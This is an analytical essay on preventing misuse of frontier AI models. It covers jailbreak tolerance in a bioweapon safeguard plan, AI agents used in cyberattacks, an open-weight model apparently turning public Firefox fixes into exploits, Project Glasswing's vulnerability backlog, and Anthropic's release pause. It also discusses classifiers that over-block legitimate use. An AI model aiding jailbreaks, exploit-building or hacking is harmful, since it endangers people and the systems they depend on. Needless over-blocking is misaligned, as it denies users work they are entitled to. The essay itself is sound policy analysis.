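Many kinds of misuse require far more than one answer from a model. Anthropic's plan for preventing the misuse of its models to build biological weapons relied on this, and allowed for a universal jailbreak that worked on one day in every five to ten. An untrained attacker who needed 20 days of help would then take 100 to 200 days to get it, and would risk losing an account each time. Some attackers would give up, and others might make a mistake that alerts the police.

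That delay is most useful while no other model can give the same help. An attacker who needs 200 days but can switch to an open-weight model after 120 days gains little from waiting for the next jailbreak. The developer would still have delayed the project by several months, which gives the authorities more time to find it.

Fast fixes can also limit a large cyberattack. If the PaperCut agents had depended on a hosted model and its developer had cut them off after a day, many of the later victims might have escaped. The attacker could have moved the agents to another model, but that would have taken time, and a less capable model might have failed more often.

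Many jailbreaks also give attackers nothing new. If Anthropic is right about the Fable 5 jailbreak, anyone who kept the exploit code could have written it with another model. This is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as an emergency, but it doesn't show that fast fixes work, because blocking a jailbreak doesn't stop attackers who can do the same thing without it.

| Misuse | What the attacker needs from the model | What a fast fix achieves |
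|---|---|---|
| Exploiting one unpatched flaw | One working exploit | Very little, unless the software's maker also issues a patch |
| Breaking into hundreds of organisations with AI agents | Access for hours or days | Protects victims the agents haven't reached |
| Building a biological weapon without training | Help over weeks or months | A long delay, until another model can help |
| Building a biological weapon as an expert stuck on one problem | Perhaps a single answer | Almost nothing once the model has given it |
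| Writing an exploit that other tools can already write | Nothing they can't get elsewhere | Almost nothing, but there is little extra harm to prevent |

The two biological cases call for different safeguards. A developer that considers only untrained attackers can tolerate an occasional jailbreak, as Anthropic did in its plan. Experts are rarer, but one could do as much harm with a single good answer, and the developer may be unable to tell from the conversation which kind of attacker it is dealing with. When a single answer could enable that harm, making it hard to obtain in the first place matters much more than responding quickly.

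### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it unveiled Mythos but said it couldn't share the model with the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology*, 2026). It gave access only to selected organisations, including the US government (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Fable 5 was released to the public on 9 June, so defenders had this level of ability to themselves for six to ten weeks.

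Mythos discovered a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that more than five million automated tests had missed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose maintainers had fixed 97 of them. These are Anthropic's own figures, quoted by Openwall (2026), a site for discussing open-source security.

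Mythos had found many more flaws than that, but people had to check each one before Anthropic reported it, and Anthropic called this step the bottleneck. Outside security firms examined 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed that about 91% were real, but only 62% deserved such a high rating.

Maintainers fell far behind in fixing the flaws reported to them. In November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. If the May and November counts are comparable, maintainers fixed about 120 flaws in six months, or 20 a month. At that rate, they would need about 20 years to fix the rest.

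The real situation is probably better than that. Anthropic may not know about every repair, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The ledger also covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out the flaws that companies such as Apple and Microsoft found in their own products. Maintainers also seem to have dealt with the worst problems first. In the spring, they had fixed 14% of the high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported (75 of 530), compared with 6% of all reported flaws.

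Some of the reports may also be wrong. In an earlier review, VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate reports in the ledger than fixed flaws, and questioned whether more than 90% of the findings could be real. It cited curl, a program for transferring data, where five reports from Mythos led to only one confirmed security flaw, though five reports are too few to judge by. A duplicate can also be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so counting duplicates with withdrawn reports makes the findings look less accurate than they were. Maintainers still have to read every report, including the wrong ones.

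Repairs are slow more because of people than because of AI. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But if that average includes only patched flaws, it leaves out the slow ones. Recent time-to-exploit figures look too short for the same reason.

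Sending maintainers a fix along with the bug report may help. Trail of Bits, a security firm running its own AI-assisted search, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%) and have yet to decide on another 213 fixes. In Anthropic's ledger, the corresponding share was about 4% in November. The two efforts cover different projects and different kinds of bug, so the ready-made fixes may not explain the whole difference. Maintainers also have to check that an AI-written fix is safe, but that should usually take less work than writing one.

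The head start was too short for open-source software. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cyber abilities, they should reach the level of April's Mythos in October or November 2026, when most of the reported flaws still had no recorded fix. Mythos may have been further ahead of its rivals than usual, which would give defenders a little longer. But attackers with a similar model would probably find some of the same flaws, just as Calif and OpenAI both found the one in PHP.

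Patching faster also puts users at risk if they don't install the patches. In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. If maintainers cleared Anthropic's backlog in a month, they would give attackers thousands of such fixes to study. The danger would mainly be to software that somebody has to update by hand, since programs that update themselves promptly would be fairly safe.

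### Limits to set before launch

A developer can also make irreversible harm less likely by launching with a wide safety margin. If a classifier wrongly blocks a biologist's question, the developer can fix the classifier and the biologist can ask again, but no fix can take back a missing step that the model has given a weapon-maker. This justifies blocking more at launch, when the developer knows least about what people will try, than a simple count of right and wrong blocks would suggest.

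A wide safety margin can still block too much legitimate use. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, complained that leading developers had added overly aggressive classifiers to reassure regulators, which severely limited what people could do with the models (华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*). Legitimate users who find a model useless may switch to one with weaker safeguards, and the more careful developer then loses their business. A wide margin is therefore easiest to defend when the developer says which blocks it considers temporary and then narrows them, as Anthropic did with biology questions.

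Checking who the users are can reduce the risk more than responding faster. In the earlier example of a rare but disastrous misuse, Developer B ran a 6.4% risk. Suppose that identity checks keep out nine in ten of the people who would misuse the model, and that successful misuses fall in proportion. Developer B's risk then drops to about 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for Developer A, which responds three times as fast but lets anyone sign up.

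Real checks may work less well than this. Attackers can steal a vetted user's account, and the most capable attackers are probably also the best at passing checks. Vetting also tends to favour large organisations, but volunteers maintain much of the code in Glasswing's backlog. A sensible compromise is to let anyone use the model for ordinary work and require identity checks only for its most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI planned to do for Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

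Some emergencies will still require a shutdown. The company should decide beforehand who can order one and on what evidence, and it should practise carrying one out. A useful drill would start at night or on a weekend with the chief executive out of reach, include the cloud partners, and measure the time from the first alarm to when the last user loses access. Staff could run most of it on a copy of the service or a small share of traffic, so that customers hardly notice. A rehearsed shutdown doesn't recover anything an attacker has already taken, but it prevents the further losses that would occur while managers worked out who was in charge.

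Developers and governments would ideally agree on the same questions in advance, since Anthropic and the White House spent 12 June arguing about them while Fable 5 was still online. Amodei now proposes that the US government be able to block dangerous releases under "a well-defined administrative process". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports giving the government this power, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risks is so immature. He is probably right, but an agreed process could at least settle who decides and how quickly the developer sees the evidence.

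### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had already pushed back some launches, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

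Some news reports confused the release pause with a separate decision to delay the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. That delay is mainly to give the company time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. The release pause has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers are good enough.

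Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. A company that released a model while already doubting its classifiers would be expecting to fix them later, and some of the harm done in the meantime would be permanent. If it paused the release instead, it would mainly lose revenue, and its customers would have to wait for a better model.

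*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because Amodei announced several things at once and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

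Much of the published criticism concerns the other measures in Amodei's essay. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly short and objects that the company won't adopt longer waits unless its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practice Anthropic holds up as an example for others "woefully inadequate".

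These critics worry mostly about losing control of much more powerful AI, so their objections don't show that the release pause fails to prevent misuse. But Amodei gave no measurable standard for the classifiers, such as how many hours they must withstand expert testing, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has met its own condition or has lost patience. Publishing a target would take little effort and make the promise much easier to trust.

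The pause also leaves the models running inside the company. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and some want to keep them for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the hacking. Holding back a release keeps the model away from outside attackers who can't steal it, but doesn't limit what the model does in the company's own tests.

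Finally, a pause by one company helps only while that company is ahead. Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could soon release an equally capable model with worse filters. The pause might delay open-weight models a little, since Patel thinks their developers find it harder to catch up when the best models stay private. Anthropic could make better use of those months by giving vetted defenders the models it is holding back, as it did with Mythos. But Glasswing's defenders already have thousands more flaws than they can fix, so they would probably gain more from paid help with repairs than from a model that finds flaws faster.
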